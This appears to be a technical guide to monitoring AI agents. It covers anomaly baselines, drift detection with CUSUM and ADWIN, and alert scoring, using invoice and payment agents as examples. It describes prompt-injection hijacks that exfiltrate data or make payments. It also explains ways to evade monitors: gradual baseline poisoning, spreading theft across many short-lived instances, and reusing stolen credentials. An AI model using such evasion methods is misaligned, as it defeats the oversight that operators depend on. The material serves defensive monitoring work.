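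Suppose a new instance makes 30 calls in its first 3 minutes. The posterior mean is (8 + 30)/(2 + 3) = 38/5 = 7.6 calls a minute. This lies between the type's average of 4 and the instance's own average of 10, with 40% of the weight on the type. After 18 minutes, the type's share falls to 2/20, or 10%. The system uses the instance's own data from the start and gives it more weight as it accumulates.

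To judge whether 30 calls is unusual, the system needs the model's prediction from before the instance started:

mean = ta/b = 3 × 4 = 12

variance = ta/b + t²a/b² = 12 + 18 = 30

The variance is 30, of which 12 is the chance variation in a count when the rate is known and 18 comes from not knowing this instance's rate. The standard deviation is √30, or about 5.5, so a count of 30 calls is (30 − 12)/5.5, or about 3.3, standard deviations above the predicted 12.

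Under the negative binomial distribution used for the prediction, about one healthy instance in 180 would score 3.3 or higher. A normal distribution has a shorter upper tail and would put the chance at about one in 2,000. With 1,000 healthy instances a day, five or six would make 30 or more calls in their first 3 minutes. A system should therefore use the exact probability instead of treating the score as normally distributed. Ignoring the differences between instances would be a much worse mistake, because a plain Poisson distribution with a mean of 12 gives a chance of about one in 110,000.

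The spread between instances also determines how useful the type's history is. With the same average of 4 calls a minute, a smaller shape means more variation:

| Shape | Standard deviation of instance rates, relative to their mean | Standard deviation of the 3-minute count | Score for 30 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35% | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 71% | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 100% | 12.5 | 1.4 |

The first row might describe new copies in the German workspace. The second might suit the invoice agent's first weeks in France, where the company expects roughly the same behaviour but is less sure. The third could describe a general assistant, for which 30 calls are hardly unusual.

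The model assumes that each instance has a steady rate and that its calls are independent. Agents tend to make calls in bursts, so three minutes of activity contain less information than the model assumes, and it gives weight to an instance's own history too quickly. A company can check this by running the model on past instances and counting how many healthy ones it would have flagged.

### Why the earlier prediction should raise the alert

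The posterior is the most up-to-date estimate of the instance's behaviour, but comparing the instance with it would understate how unusual the 30 calls are, because the posterior already includes them. The more extreme the behaviour, the further it moves the estimate. Here the posterior puts the rate at 7.6 calls a minute, or about 23 calls in 3 minutes, and 30 isn't far above that.

The problem continues if the system updates its baseline after every interval. For the next 3 minutes, the posterior predicts 22.8 calls with a standard deviation of 6.0. If the hijacked instance makes another 30 calls, it scores only 1.2, so the same attack that looked suspicious in the first 3 minutes now looks normal.

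Comparing the running total with the type's original prediction avoids this. The prediction for 6 minutes is 24 calls with a standard deviation of 9.8, so a total of 60 is 3.7 standard deviations too high. The score has risen because the instance has kept making calls at an unusually high rate.

The posterior is still useful. If an analyst checks the instance and finds it is handling an unusually long invoice, the system can use 7.6 calls a minute as the expected rate for the rest of the run. It can also detect a sudden change in an instance that runs fast for a harmless reason. But the system should score behaviour before using it to update a baseline, and a high score is a good reason to delay the update.

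### Baselines from tests

A new type of agent has no production runs, but its developers probably tested it. They could run the negotiating agent on several hundred old cases, record its tool calls and destinations, and use that record as its first baseline.

A group of container developers has proposed something similar for software that a company buys. iximiuz Labs' online exercise *Software Bill of Behavior* describes a profile of normal behaviour that the vendor records and ships with its product, so the customer can detect tampering without its own learning period. A profile recorded in one place may not fit another, so the exercise installs the same application on a second Kubernetes system with a different network, storage and file paths.

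The other weakness is that the learning phase may not cover everything an agent legitimately does. In the iximiuz Labs exercise, the application is meant to send a network test message, and the user triggers it once or a few times during the learning phase. An agent can do far more. If it were tested only on clean invoices, it would send no emails to suppliers during the tests, and the first real dispute would look like an attack. The test database may also be smaller than the real one, and the test mailbox may contain none of the strange attachments that suppliers send.

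Test data is therefore a better guide to which tools an agent uses than to how often it uses them. The company can treat tests as a weak prior by giving them a small weight in the gamma–Poisson model, so that real runs soon outweigh them. The tests should include difficult cases, such as missing orders and wrong prices. Tests with planted prompt injections can also show what a hijacked run looks like, but the company should keep those runs out of the normal baseline.

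### Declared tools and fixed limits

An agent's definition already lists its tools, and its developers can list the destinations it should need. If the negotiating agent's list contains the supplier register, the payment calendar and email, any attempt to reach payroll is suspicious from the first minute. According to Red Hat's *guide to anomaly detection with containers and kubernetes*, anomaly detection becomes more accurate as an environment becomes more declarative and locked down. It contrasts containers with virtual machines that each run several applications, where the range of possible activity is much wider.

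A declaration has to be detailed to be useful. "May send email" covers both a routine question to a supplier and a stolen list of bank details. A list of approved recipients would separate them, but someone has to add each new supplier, and an out-of-date list will produce false alerts. Developers may also declare more than the agent needs to keep it from failing. The declaration then duplicates the agent's permissions and misses the same misuse.

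A fixed limit on quantity needs no history, so it works from a new agent's first run. An example is the rule that no invoice requires the bank details of more than five suppliers. But such a limit permits any theft that stays below it. An attacker who controls 1,000 short-lived instances can read five suppliers' details with each and collect 5,000 without breaking the rule. A limit on the total for the agent type or workspace would catch this, although the company would have to set it high enough to allow for the end-of-month workload.

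Limits are also hard to set for a new agent, and a guessed limit may stop legitimate work on the first complicated case. One sensible approach is to start with a tight limit on actions that could do serious harm, such as changing bank details, and a looser one on ordinary reads, then revise both once that type of agent has a history.

### Comparing steps within a run

An agent's behaviour early in a run can serve as the baseline for the rest of that run. If an agent reads about ten records per invoice for the first twenty invoices in a batch and 500 for the twenty-first, the change is obvious even if the agent started an hour ago. This comparison doesn't require an identity that lasts beyond the run, so it works for temporary agents, even when the records for their type are poor.

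Comparing each call with earlier calls in the same run works much less well when the run is short. In a run with six calls, only five come before the last one, so the smallest possible p-value for that call is one in six. Steps within a run also differ for good reasons. The invoice agent reads first and sends email last, so its final step always looks unlike its earlier ones. Comparing each step with the same stage of other runs would solve this, but that again requires history for the agent type.

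If an attack comes at the start of a session, there is no earlier normal behaviour to compare it with. The invoice is the first thing the agent reads, so hidden text in it can affect every later step. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "cold start" in a different sense, for an agent whose conversation history contains no regular tasks yet, and finds that agents are less safe in this state. The first steps of a session may therefore be the riskiest to accept as normal without checking.

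The paper recommends giving an agent 5 to 10 rounds of ordinary tasks before users work with it, and keeping those rounds in its conversation history. This warm-up is a safety measure for the model, but it could also help with monitoring by providing a few tasks known to be harmless for comparison. The company would have to label these tasks in the logs. If every session began with the same ten exercises, including them in the baseline for that type of agent would make the agents' work look more uniform than it is.

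### Carrying a baseline to another host

An agent that is new to one system may already have a baseline on another. Sharif's draft standard allows the old host to send that baseline to the new one, so that the agent "carries its behavioural history with it". The sender must sign the baseline, state how long it is valid and name the agent or peer group it describes. When an agent moves between organisations, the hosts must verify each other, and the recipient shouldn't rely on an unsigned baseline.

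A signature can't show that the baseline describes healthy behaviour. If the old host built the baseline from an agent that was already stealing data, the baseline would include the theft as normal activity, and every host that accepted it would make the same mistake. The draft's requirement for a separate long-term baseline makes gradual manipulation easier to notice, but it doesn't help if the agent was compromised from the start.

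An imported baseline may also fit poorly, for the same reasons as in a new workspace. The recipient could import the tool mix and costs but leave out the destinations, which would also protect privacy. A list of payment recipients or busy hours can reveal a lot about a business, and the draft says companies should treat baselines as confidential. The format is also incomplete. Two parties need a standard form for baseline records to calculate the same hash, but the appendix meant to specify that form contains only a note that the author omitted the specification.

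### Attaching history to an owner or credential

When the logs don't record an agent's type, a system can attach the agent's history to its service account or to the person who started the run. An account such as svc-agent-bot may have existed for two years, even though each agent that uses it runs for half an hour, and the person may have an even longer history. Either can help the system recognise activity that is unusual for the department or the account.

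A credential's history can also hide an attacker. Someone who steals an old credential can make bulk reads that look normal if another agent has already used it for bulk reads. An owner's history can mislead too. A developer who has only run harmless test agents may start a new one with access to customer data, and the earlier agents' behaviour is a poor guide to how it should behave.

An agent's owner or credential is therefore a useful second reference, but a poor substitute for the agent's type. It helps most with checks on the owner or credential itself, such as whether this developer normally starts 200 agents in an hour or whether this key normally connects from another country.

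### ARMO's objection to baselines for each pod

Ben Naim (2026), head of product management at the Kubernetes security vendor ARMO, rejects the usual approach more firmly. *Detecting Intent Drift in AI Agents With Runtime Behavioral Data* calls behavioural baselines for AI agents on Kubernetes "a category error" and compares a 24-hour learning period with pods that live for an average of four hours. The system starts again with every pod, so it never finishes learning, and no setting can fix that. Ben Naim gives no measurements of pod lifetimes, but the argument holds for any pod that lives for less time than its learning period.

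His example is a customer-support agent in a pod that is twelve minutes old. A hidden instruction in a customer's ticket leads the agent to read a table of personal data and send it to an outside address. A system with a baseline for each pod marks the alert as low confidence because the pod has too little history. Nine other new pods are producing similar alerts, so the real attack is hard to pick out. ARMO's product keeps its baseline for the Deployment, which has weeks of history. No pod in that Deployment has ever read the table or contacted the address, so both actions stand out.

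Ben Naim's argument is a good one for pooling, and it still relies on a behavioural baseline. He objects to the choice of entity, and writes near the end that the alternative is "not 'no baselines'". Nine days later, ARMO's co-founder Hirschberg (2026), in *AI Workload Baseline and Drift Detection*, made the narrower claim that per-pod baselines fail and Deployment-level ones work, because a new pod inherits its Deployment's profile. The products from Red Hat, Check Point and Sysdig already worked similarly.

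Splunk's *The Insider Threat That Doesn’t Sleep* contradicts the "category error" claim, describing agents as "A new entity type, not a new paradigm". Splunk sees getting enough telemetry as the main difficulty. Splunk and ARMO both sell monitoring products, and their practical advice differs less than their slogans. Both call for a baseline and for records that connect a short-lived process with something more permanent.

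Ben Naim's other objections are harder to answer by pooling. An agent's behaviour varies with each prompt, and its destinations may vary too. If one Deployment runs a general assistant, its combined history will be as broad as the work people give it. A Deployment may also include several types of agent, since one pod may host agents with different instructions. In both cases the history is of little use unless the system can link each action to an agent and a task.

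The weakest claim is that ARMO's detection works from the first action of the first pod "in a brand-new Deployment". A sensor can record that action immediately, but the Deployment has no history, so flagging the action as new to the Deployment is meaningless. ARMO's *Threat Detection*, the product's documentation, describes a learning phase in which the product observes containers and stores a profile of their normal behaviour. ARMO says elsewhere that this phase usually lasts 24 hours. During it, the product can still look for known attack patterns, such as the text of a prompt injection. But if the company's new negotiating agent leaks payment dates through its ordinary email tool on its first morning, a Deployment-level baseline has no earlier runs to compare with the leak.

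## Detecting drift and separating legitimate change from compromise

The scores described so far each cover one run or one day, whereas drift is a lasting change in behaviour. If the invoice agent reads 60 records for one badly disputed invoice and ten for the next, it has had one unusual run. If it reads 13 for every invoice from Tuesday onwards, it has drifted, even though no single run stands out.

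Agents' behaviour changes whenever a company updates them or gives them different work, so drift alone isn't evidence of an attack. Statistical methods can detect a shift and estimate roughly when it began, but finding the cause takes other information, above all a record of what the company changed.

### Causes of a lasting shift

Each cause tends to affect some measurements more than others and to appear at a particular level. The table gives expectations based on how agents work, not measured rates.

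| Cause | What tends to change | What usually stays the same | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Tokens, run time, number and order of steps | Destinations and credentials | Every agent type that uses the model |
| Edited instructions | Mix and order of tools, share of cases passed to a person | Credentials and data sources | One agent type |
| New tool | First use of the tool and the system behind it | Work with the older tools | The types that receive the tool |
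| Accumulated memory | Input tokens, errors and repeated lookups, often gradually | Permissions and available tools | One instance, or a workspace with shared memory |
| Different work | Number and length of runs, new addresses | Tools and credentials | One workspace |
| Compromise | Data read, destinations, credentials | Whatever the attacker has no need to change | One instance or credential, or every agent that reads a poisoned document |

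Hirschberg gives an example of a harmless shift that is consistent with a model update. After the update, on a Friday, a customer-support agent takes 40% longer to respond and looks things up less often. Its destinations and credentials stay the same, and its use of computing resources stays within 15% of the normal range.

The level also helps narrow down the cause. If token use rises in every workspace on the same day, a new model version is a more likely explanation than a stolen key. But compromise has no distinctive pattern, so a hijacked agent that opens an unfamiliar table can look just like an agent with a new tool.

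### Drift from accumulated memory

Some agents keep notes or past conversations and consult them in later runs, so their behaviour can change without a new release. Suppose the invoice agent has noted that one supplier always gives a 2% discount. If it loses that note, it may start passing all the supplier's invoices to a clerk.

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, studied this kind of gradual change in 847 simulated workflows, in which several agents worked together on business tasks. The paper combines 12 measurements into a score where 1 means perfect stability. These include the similarity of answers, the choice and order of tools, and how often a person has to step in. The first 20 interactions served as the baseline. Rath calculated the score over rolling windows of 50 interactions and counted drift as detected when the score was below 0.75 in three windows in a row.

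With a looser limit of 0.85, drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions. Drifting systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable systems, and used 52% more tokens. These results come from a simulation, not deployed agents, so the speed of the drift depends on the simulation's assumptions. The paper is about reliability and does not test whether the score would reveal an attack.

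Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, used real models but artificial histories. Their benchmark, AgingBench, generates 50 to 200 sessions of conversation in which facts accumulate, change and resemble one another. At intervals, it asks the agent questions with known answers. The researchers tested ten memory systems in more than 400 runs and measured four problems:

- **Compression.** The agent loses details when it summarises its memory. A system that wrote its own notes with GPT-4o-mini had lost 76% of the tested facts by session 50, compared with 9% when it used the newer GPT-6 Luna.
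- **Interference.** Similar entries crowd out the right one. A system that stored and searched the full history lost no facts, but its accuracy on them still fell by 37 percentage points between sessions 8 and 50.
- **Revision.** The agent answers with an old value after the fact has changed.
- **Maintenance.** Someone replaces the model that maintains the memory, and the agent loses facts it had kept.

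To measure the last problem, Zhu and colleagues replaced the model at session 30 and compared the result with a paired run that kept the old one. In the worst case, a memory that Claude Haiku 4.5 had maintained kept 64 percentage points fewer of its stored facts than in the paired run. Systems that searched a stored history barely changed, and some self-written memories kept more facts after the swap. The losses occurred as the new model rewrote the memory in later sessions, so a shift caused by a release may appear well after the release date.

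AgingBench also measures reliability, not security, and it scores answers instead of telemetry. Many of the wrong answers were well formed, and the agents rarely indicated that they lacked the answer. A system that counts tool calls and bytes could therefore miss this kind of drift.

*DriftGuard* (2026) looks for the effects of changed memory in an agent's actions. It checks for changes in the agent's choice of tool, the tool's inputs (including destinations), or the order and purpose of the calls, and assesses separately whether a change is harmful. For example, a new note in memory might lead the invoice agent to look up an order by supplier instead of by number and reach the same result. If the note leads it to send the result to an attacker, the change is a security violation.

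### Comparing a recent window with a reference window

The simplest way to detect drift is to compare two sets of runs:

1. Choose a reference window, such as 1,000 past runs that appear healthy.
2. Collect a recent window, such as the latest 200 runs.
3. Calculate how much the two distributions differ.
4. Raise an alert if the difference is above a threshold. Otherwise, move the recent window forward and repeat.

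*Recursive Governance* (2026) names two standard measures for the third step, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the Population Stability Index. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test suits a continuous measurement such as run time. For every possible run time, it compares the share of runs in each window that took no longer than that, and it reports the largest gap. If two windows of n and m independent runs come from the same distribution, the gap exceeds this value about 5% of the time:

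threshold = 1.36 × √((n + m) / (nm))

For windows of 1,000 and 200 runs, the threshold is about 0.105. In normally distributed data, a lasting rise of one standard deviation eventually produces a gap of 0.38. But at first, most of the recent window still consists of runs from before the change, so the expected gap reaches the threshold only after about 55 new runs, just over a quarter of the window.

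A recent window of 20 runs would reach its own threshold of 0.31 after about 16 new runs, but it would usually miss a rise of half a standard deviation because the expected gap would be only 0.20. Shorter windows are therefore better for detecting large shifts but worse for small ones.

The Population Stability Index compares proportions, as the Jensen–Shannon divergence does:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

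Here pᵢ is a tool's share of calls in the reference window and qᵢ its share in the recent one. If the invoice agent's outgoing emails rise from 10% to 20% of its calls while database lookups fall from 50% to 40%, the index is 0.09. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 is stable, so a system that followed it would ignore a doubling in the share of emails. The index also becomes infinite when the agent uses a tool for the first time, so new tools need a separate check.

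Frequent comparisons add false alarms. If a company compares ten measurements once a day, each with a false positive rate of 5%, it can expect a false alarm every other day.

The choice of measurement matters as much as the choice of test. *Recursive Governance* describes an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications but now for different reasons. Comparing its decisions would reveal no drift. Similarly, the invoice agent could stop looking up the orders and still match the same share of invoices, but comparing its tool sequences would reveal the change.

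### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, dates from 1954 and was developed for quality control. It adds up small deviations in the same direction until the total is too large to put down to chance. To use it, a company first converts each run's measurement into a z-score, z, against a fixed baseline. It starts with S = 0 and updates S after every run:

S = max(0, S + z − 0.5)

The system raises an alarm when S reaches 5. Subtracting 0.5 makes S tend to fall while the agent behaves normally, and the maximum keeps it from dropping below zero. Without that lower limit, S could fall far below zero during a long quiet period and hide a later rise.

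Suppose the invoice agent's run times rise by about one standard deviation:

| Run | z | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 5.9 (alarm) |

None of these runs would trigger an alert set at three standard deviations, but together they trigger CUSUM on the tenth run. The last time S was zero also gives an estimate of when the shift began, here just before run 1.

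The table below shows the average number of runs before an alarm for CUSUM and for a limit of three standard deviations on single runs, assuming the scores are independent and normally distributed.

| Lasting rise, in standard deviations | CUSUM | Single-run limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | About 930 | About 740 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 161 |
| 1 | 10 | 44 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2 |

CUSUM detects a rise of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the single-run limit, with slightly fewer false alarms. It makes sense to use both, because the single-run limit is a little faster for very large shifts and also detects a lone run at four standard deviations. CUSUM would miss that run if S started from zero, since S would reach only 3.5.

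At 200 invoices a day, one false alarm in 930 runs is about one every five days. If the company raises the alarm level from 5 to 8, it can expect a false alarm about every three months, and a rise of one standard deviation still takes only about 16 runs to catch. To detect falls, such as when an agent skips its usual checks, the company needs a second total that uses −z in place of z.

### When the scores are not independent or normal

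These averages assume that the scores are independent, roughly normal, and measured against an accurate baseline. Agent data often break all of these assumptions.

Token counts and records read have long upper tails, so large values push S up too quickly. Taking logarithms helps here too, as does scoring each batch of runs by its average.

Neighbouring runs can also resemble each other, because one supplier sends twenty difficult invoices together or a database is slow all morning. If the correlation between neighbouring scores is 0.5, and halves with each further run between them, a long sum of scores has three times the variance it would have if they were independent. False alarms come much more often than once in 930 runs as a result. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for a change in how each interaction depends on the past, instead of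 assuming independence. The company could predict each run's time from the invoice's length and the previous few runs, and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors.

A baseline built from few runs causes a similar problem. With 16 runs, the estimated mean is typically wrong by a quarter of a standard deviation. If the estimate is too low by that much, CUSUM raises a false alarm about every 140 healthy runs.

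Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, shows how hard detection can be with real model output. The study, which involved no deployed agents or attacks, had language models track budgets, stock and similar records through 100-turn conversations. When the models saw the full conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within about 20 turns, so the decline began during the period meant to define normal behaviour.

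In a second condition, the models received a correct summary at every turn, which left only the planned changes in difficulty. Şenol set up the detectors on one model and applied them unchanged to two others. CUSUM on average accuracy caught 6 of 18 changes within 33 turns for one of those two models and 1 of 18 for the other. A company can't safely copy thresholds between models and should recalibrate them using healthy runs of the agent it wants to monitor.

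In Şenol's simulations, CUSUM and similar detectors reliably caught a change within 33 turns of a single conversation only if accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points. Pooling six conversations let them catch a fall of 20 points, and pooling 18 let them catch a fall of 10. Pooling data from all copies of the invoice agent should similarly reveal smaller shifts in the agent type as a whole, although it can hide a change in a single copy.

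### An adaptive window

A fixed window can be too short for a small shift or too long for a sudden one. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, changes the window's length to fit the data. It works with values between 0 and 1:

1. Add the newest value to the window.
2. Try different ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part.
3. For each split, compare the difference between the two averages with a threshold, ε.
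4. If a difference exceeds ε, report a change and drop the oldest values. Repeat until no split exceeds its threshold.

A common version of the threshold is:

ε = √((2/m) σ² ln(2n/δ)) + (2/(3m)) ln(2n/δ)

Here n is the number of values in the window, σ² is their variance, and δ sets how sensitive the test is. The quantity m is 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁), where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts. A split with very few values on one side has a small m and therefore a high threshold.

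Suppose the invoice agent passed 30 of 600 older invoices to a clerk, or 5%, and then 30 of the next 120, or 25%. With δ = 0.05, m is 100 and ε is about 0.19. The rates differ by 0.20, which exceeds ε, so ADWIN reports a change and discards old values. After only 60 invoices at the new rate, ε would have been 0.28, so ADWIN would not yet have reported a change.

ADWIN keeps a window of recent values that grows while the agent is stable, making it more sensitive to small shifts. When it detects a change, it drops the older values, and the remaining ones become the new baseline. This is convenient after a legitimate release, but ADWIN adapts to misuse just as readily. The company therefore has to keep the old data elsewhere and have someone check each reported change.

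Small errors in the code can also disable the method. Şenol's first version of ADWIN never raised an alarm because it left out the threshold's variance term. Correcting the error didn't change the study's conclusions, but the failure is a good reason to test a detector on artificial shifts before relying on it.

### Matching the shift to a change log

The most useful test is whether the company changed something that would explain the shift. This requires a change log that records each release's time, its type, the agents it affects and the behaviour it should change. After an alarm, the system can:

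1. Estimate when the shift began.
2. Look for earlier changes to the same agent type, workspace, model or tools.
3. Check whether one of those changes explains the measurements that moved.
4. Send a shift with a matching release for review, and a shift without one for investigation.

If a review finds that a new model takes longer but does the work correctly, the company updates the baseline. An investigation starts with the agent's inputs, credentials and destinations.

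Hirschberg applies three tests to a shift in an agent's behaviour. "Deployment correlation" checks whether the shift matches a release, pattern continuity checks whether the agent's other behaviour has stayed the same, and the resource bounds test checks whether its use of processors, memory and the network is still in the usual range. A shift that fails all three gets high priority.

Hirschberg also shows why timing alone isn't enough to attribute a change in behaviour to a release. A data-analysis agent starts using a cloud role it has never used before, two hours after a release that only revised its instructions, which doesn't normally require new permissions. For the invoice agent, a change to the wording of its emails could explain longer messages, but not visits to the payroll database.

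Coincidences are common when a company releases often. If it makes one release a week and accepts any release in the previous 24 hours as a match, about one unrelated shift in seven will match by chance, and if it releases every day, every shift will.

Sharif's draft standard would make the log harder to falsify. It requires a signed record whenever code, a dependency or the model version changes, and treats an abrupt shift without an earlier record as a warning.

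A missing record doesn't prove an attack either, because tools can change without a release by the company. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to 59 tools on 16 public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools. Over eleven weeks, the responses of 7 tools changed, although every server's recorded version stayed the same. Three changed after a reinstallation brought in a different version of a supporting library. The other four relied on outside services, three of them for weather data, which naturally changes.

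A change log limited to the company's own releases would contain none of these changes. The company can extend it by recording the versions of supporting libraries and regularly sending test requests to important tools. If a tool's responses change, the analyst then has another possible explanation. But Chen and colleagues note that such tests can't reveal a tool that secretly sends data elsewhere while giving the same responses.

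### Why a recorded release can still be dangerous

A release can explain a shift in an agent's behaviour and still cause harm. An attacker may have tampered with a library the developers included, or a dishonest developer may have made and recorded the change. Hirschberg gives the example of an agent that sends much more data over the network after a model update. The timing matches, but the update could be compromised or expose more data than anyone intended.

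A release may also make an agent easier to hijack without changing its ordinary work. A new model could handle clean invoices exactly as before but be more likely to obey hidden instructions. The first attack might come weeks later, when nobody thinks of the release as recent.

Releasing a change to a few copies first is safer. If three of the 30 invoice agents get the new model and the other 27 keep the old one, the company can compare them on the same day's work. Any difference is then probably due to the release rather than to unusual invoices. The reviewer still has to decide whether the difference is acceptable, and should look especially closely at new destinations, credentials and types of data.

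### Updating the baseline

If a legitimate release, such as a new model, makes every run 40% longer, a baseline that never changes may flag every run from then on. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as unusual. It recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for the first baseline, and then suggests weekly rolling windows for agents that are still changing and monthly or longer windows for stable ones.

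A baseline that updates quickly soon treats misuse as normal. Suppose a hijacked agent does about the same amount of work each day and the system compares it with the median of a rolling window. The hijacked behaviour becomes the median once it fills more than half of the window. This takes four days with a seven-day window, 16 with a 30-day window and 46 with a 90-day window.

Sharif's draft requires comparing an agent's current behaviour with both its 24-hour and its 90-day baseline. An invoice agent that suddenly contacts twenty new addresses deviates from both. A month-end rush may look unusual compared with yesterday but familiar compared with the past 90 days. If today's behaviour resembles yesterday's but differs from the past 90 days, the short baseline already includes a shift. The draft treats a significant difference between the two baselines as a warning in itself.

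A legitimate release causes the same disagreement, which may last for weeks while the old behaviour remains in the 90-day data. Reviewers need the change log here too. Once a reviewer approves a release, the company can start new baselines for the measurements that the release was meant to change. A new model might justify new baselines for tokens and run time, while the agent's long history of destinations stays in use. Keeping the old baselines helps if the company returns to the previous version.

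The system should leave flagged runs out of the baseline until someone has reviewed them. If nobody reviews them, the baseline doesn't update and the alerts continue, so each alert needs an owner and a deadline.

### Gradual poisoning

An attacker may try to change an agent's behaviour slowly enough that the baseline adapts to the change. Each day looks much like the one before, even though the total change is large. Sharif calls this baseline poisoning, and relies on the long-term baseline and on peer groups to detect it. An agent that has changed gradually over two months may still look unusual next to other copies of it, unless the attacker has changed all the copies together.

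Even a rolling 90-day baseline eventually absorbs a change that is slow enough. A company can therefore keep an older reference that a person has reviewed and only a person can replace. Fixed limits, such as the one on bank details per invoice, serve the same purpose. For an agent whose normal behaviour was malicious from the start, Sharif recommends verifying its model, dependencies and added skills before deployment.

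## Turning anomaly scores into alerts and responses

The checks described so far can give one run of the invoice agent anomaly scores for its resource use, data volume, destinations and difference from its peers. The system then has to combine these scores, decide whether the result justifies an alert, and choose a response.

### Combining the scores

The simplest way to combine the scores is a weighted sum. Suppose each of the four scores runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.25, and the system raises an alert at 0.5. A hijacked run emails one supplier's bank details to a new address, so it scores 1 for destinations and 0.1 for each of the other three. The total is only 0.325 because the three normal scores dilute the extreme one, so the system raises no alert. A system that uses a weighted sum should therefore also raise an alert when any single score is extreme.

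If the scores are p-values, the system can use Fisher's method. For k independent p-values whose product is P, the combined p-value is:

combined p = P × Σ (−ln P)ʲ / j!, with j running from 0 to k − 1

Four p-values of 0.05 multiply to 0.00000625, but their combined p-value is 0.0023. The product alone would exaggerate how unusual the run is, because even four ordinary values of 0.5 multiply to about 0.06.

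The scores are rarely independent, though. Processing a forty-page invoice uses more tokens, involves more data, and makes the agent look different from copies that happened to receive short invoices. In the extreme case, all four p-values are always equal, so all four fall to 0.05 or below in 5% of healthy runs. A threshold of 0.0023 would then flag 5,000 of 100,000 healthy runs, instead of the 230 expected if the scores were independent.

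A company can avoid this by keeping only one score from measurements that rise and fall together, such as tokens, cost and run time. It can also multiply the smallest p-value by the number of checks, which is safe however the checks are related. With four checks, values of 0.05 on all of them give 0.2, while a single value of 0.0001 gives 0.0004. With enough history, the best option is usually to calculate the combined score for thousands of past healthy runs and see how often each value occurs, because those runs contain the same correlations.

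Another method adds up points for each case, such as a run or a day's work. A new recipient might add 30 points, a bulk read 40 and a long run 10, and a total of 60 might trigger an alert. Exabeam says its analytics weight actions by relevance, but its description gives no formula. *Microsoft Entra ID Protection*, a page that tracks Microsoft's documentation, describes a related method for human users that evaluates connected signals from the same time window together.

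Points have the same problem with correlated signals, and they also grow with the amount of work. If a healthy run collects half a point on average, 200 healthy runs a day collect 100 points. Forty visits to one unfamiliar table could also add points forty times unless the system counts that signal once. It makes sense to total the points for each run and keep a separate total for the agent type, to catch a theft that an attacker spreads over many runs.

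### Sharif's payment example

Sharif's draft standard illustrates a combined score with an online shop's payment agent. The agent normally produces 8 events a minute, 40% of them payments. A typical payment is around $40, and 95% go through Stripe. A prompt injection then makes the agent attempt $5,000 payments to a new recipient through another payment method, x402. It produces 15 events in 30 seconds, all of them payments, and the system raises an alert that recommends suspending the agent.

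The alert is clearly justified, but some of the signals behind it are weaker than they look:

- **Payment method.** Methods other than Stripe make up 5% of payments, so a rule that flagged them would flag one benign payment in 20. The agent makes about 192 payments an hour, so this rule alone would produce about ten alerts an hour.
- **Mix of events.** If events were independent, the chance of 15 payments in a row would be 0.4¹⁵, or about 0.000001. But events within one task are not independent, and a batch of refunds might consist almost entirely of payments. If 90% of payments lead straight to another payment, the chance is 0.4 × 0.9¹⁴, or about 9%.
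- **Event rate.** The agent averages 4 events in 30 seconds. Under a Poisson distribution, only one half-minute in 50,000 would contain 15 or more. If the agent works in bursts and the variance is 12 instead of 4, a negative binomial distribution gives one in 73, which is about 13 times in an eight-hour day.

A batch of refunds could produce both the high rate and the unusual mix, so multiplying their probabilities would count one cause twice.

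The amount is much better evidence, since $5,000 is 125 times a typical payment. The draft describes the amounts as log-normal but gives no spread. If the standard deviation of their natural logarithms is 1, about two-thirds of payments fall between $15 and $109, and a $5,000 payment is 4.8 standard deviations above the centre. The example's detection steps don't use the amount. The draft's minimal baseline and list of score components include neither the amount nor the payment method, so a developer would have to add both.

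The top of the draft's scale is the agent's largest past deviation, which a new agent doesn't have yet. After a few quiet runs, its largest might be 1.2 standard deviations, so the next slightly busy run would get the highest possible score. If the agent's type has a history, the system could use the largest deviation from that history instead.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, and 10 of these are compromised. A system detects 90% of the compromised runs and has a false positive rate of 0.5%. It raises 9 true alerts and about 500 false ones, so under 2% of its alerts are real. Checking a day's alerts would take about 85 hours at ten minutes each.

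*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) concludes that a detector's usefulness depends mainly on how well it suppresses false alarms, rather than on how many attacks it recognises. Attacks are so rare that even a small error rate on benign events produces far more false alerts than true ones.

Ten compromised runs a day is also a pessimistic assumption. If the company had one a week, only about one alert in 3,900 would be real. In the original example, half the alerts would be real if the system flagged only one in 11,000 healthy runs and still caught 90% of attacks. Raising the alert threshold enough to get so few false positives would probably make the system miss many attacks.

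Information about the run can help more than a higher threshold. Suppose 10% of runs handle sensitive data, such as bank details, and these include 8 of the 10 compromised runs. The company treats only alerts from these runs as urgent and leaves the rest for a daily review. For an alert to be urgent, it then also requires that the agent has contacted a recipient missing from the supplier register, which is true of 60% of compromised runs.

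| Urgent alerts | Real per day | False per day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged runs | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| Flagged runs with sensitive data | 7.2 | 50 | 13% |
| The same, with an unregistered recipient in 1% of the false alerts | 4.3 | 0.5 | 90% |
| The same, with an unregistered recipient in 20% of the false alerts | 4.3 | 10 | 30% |

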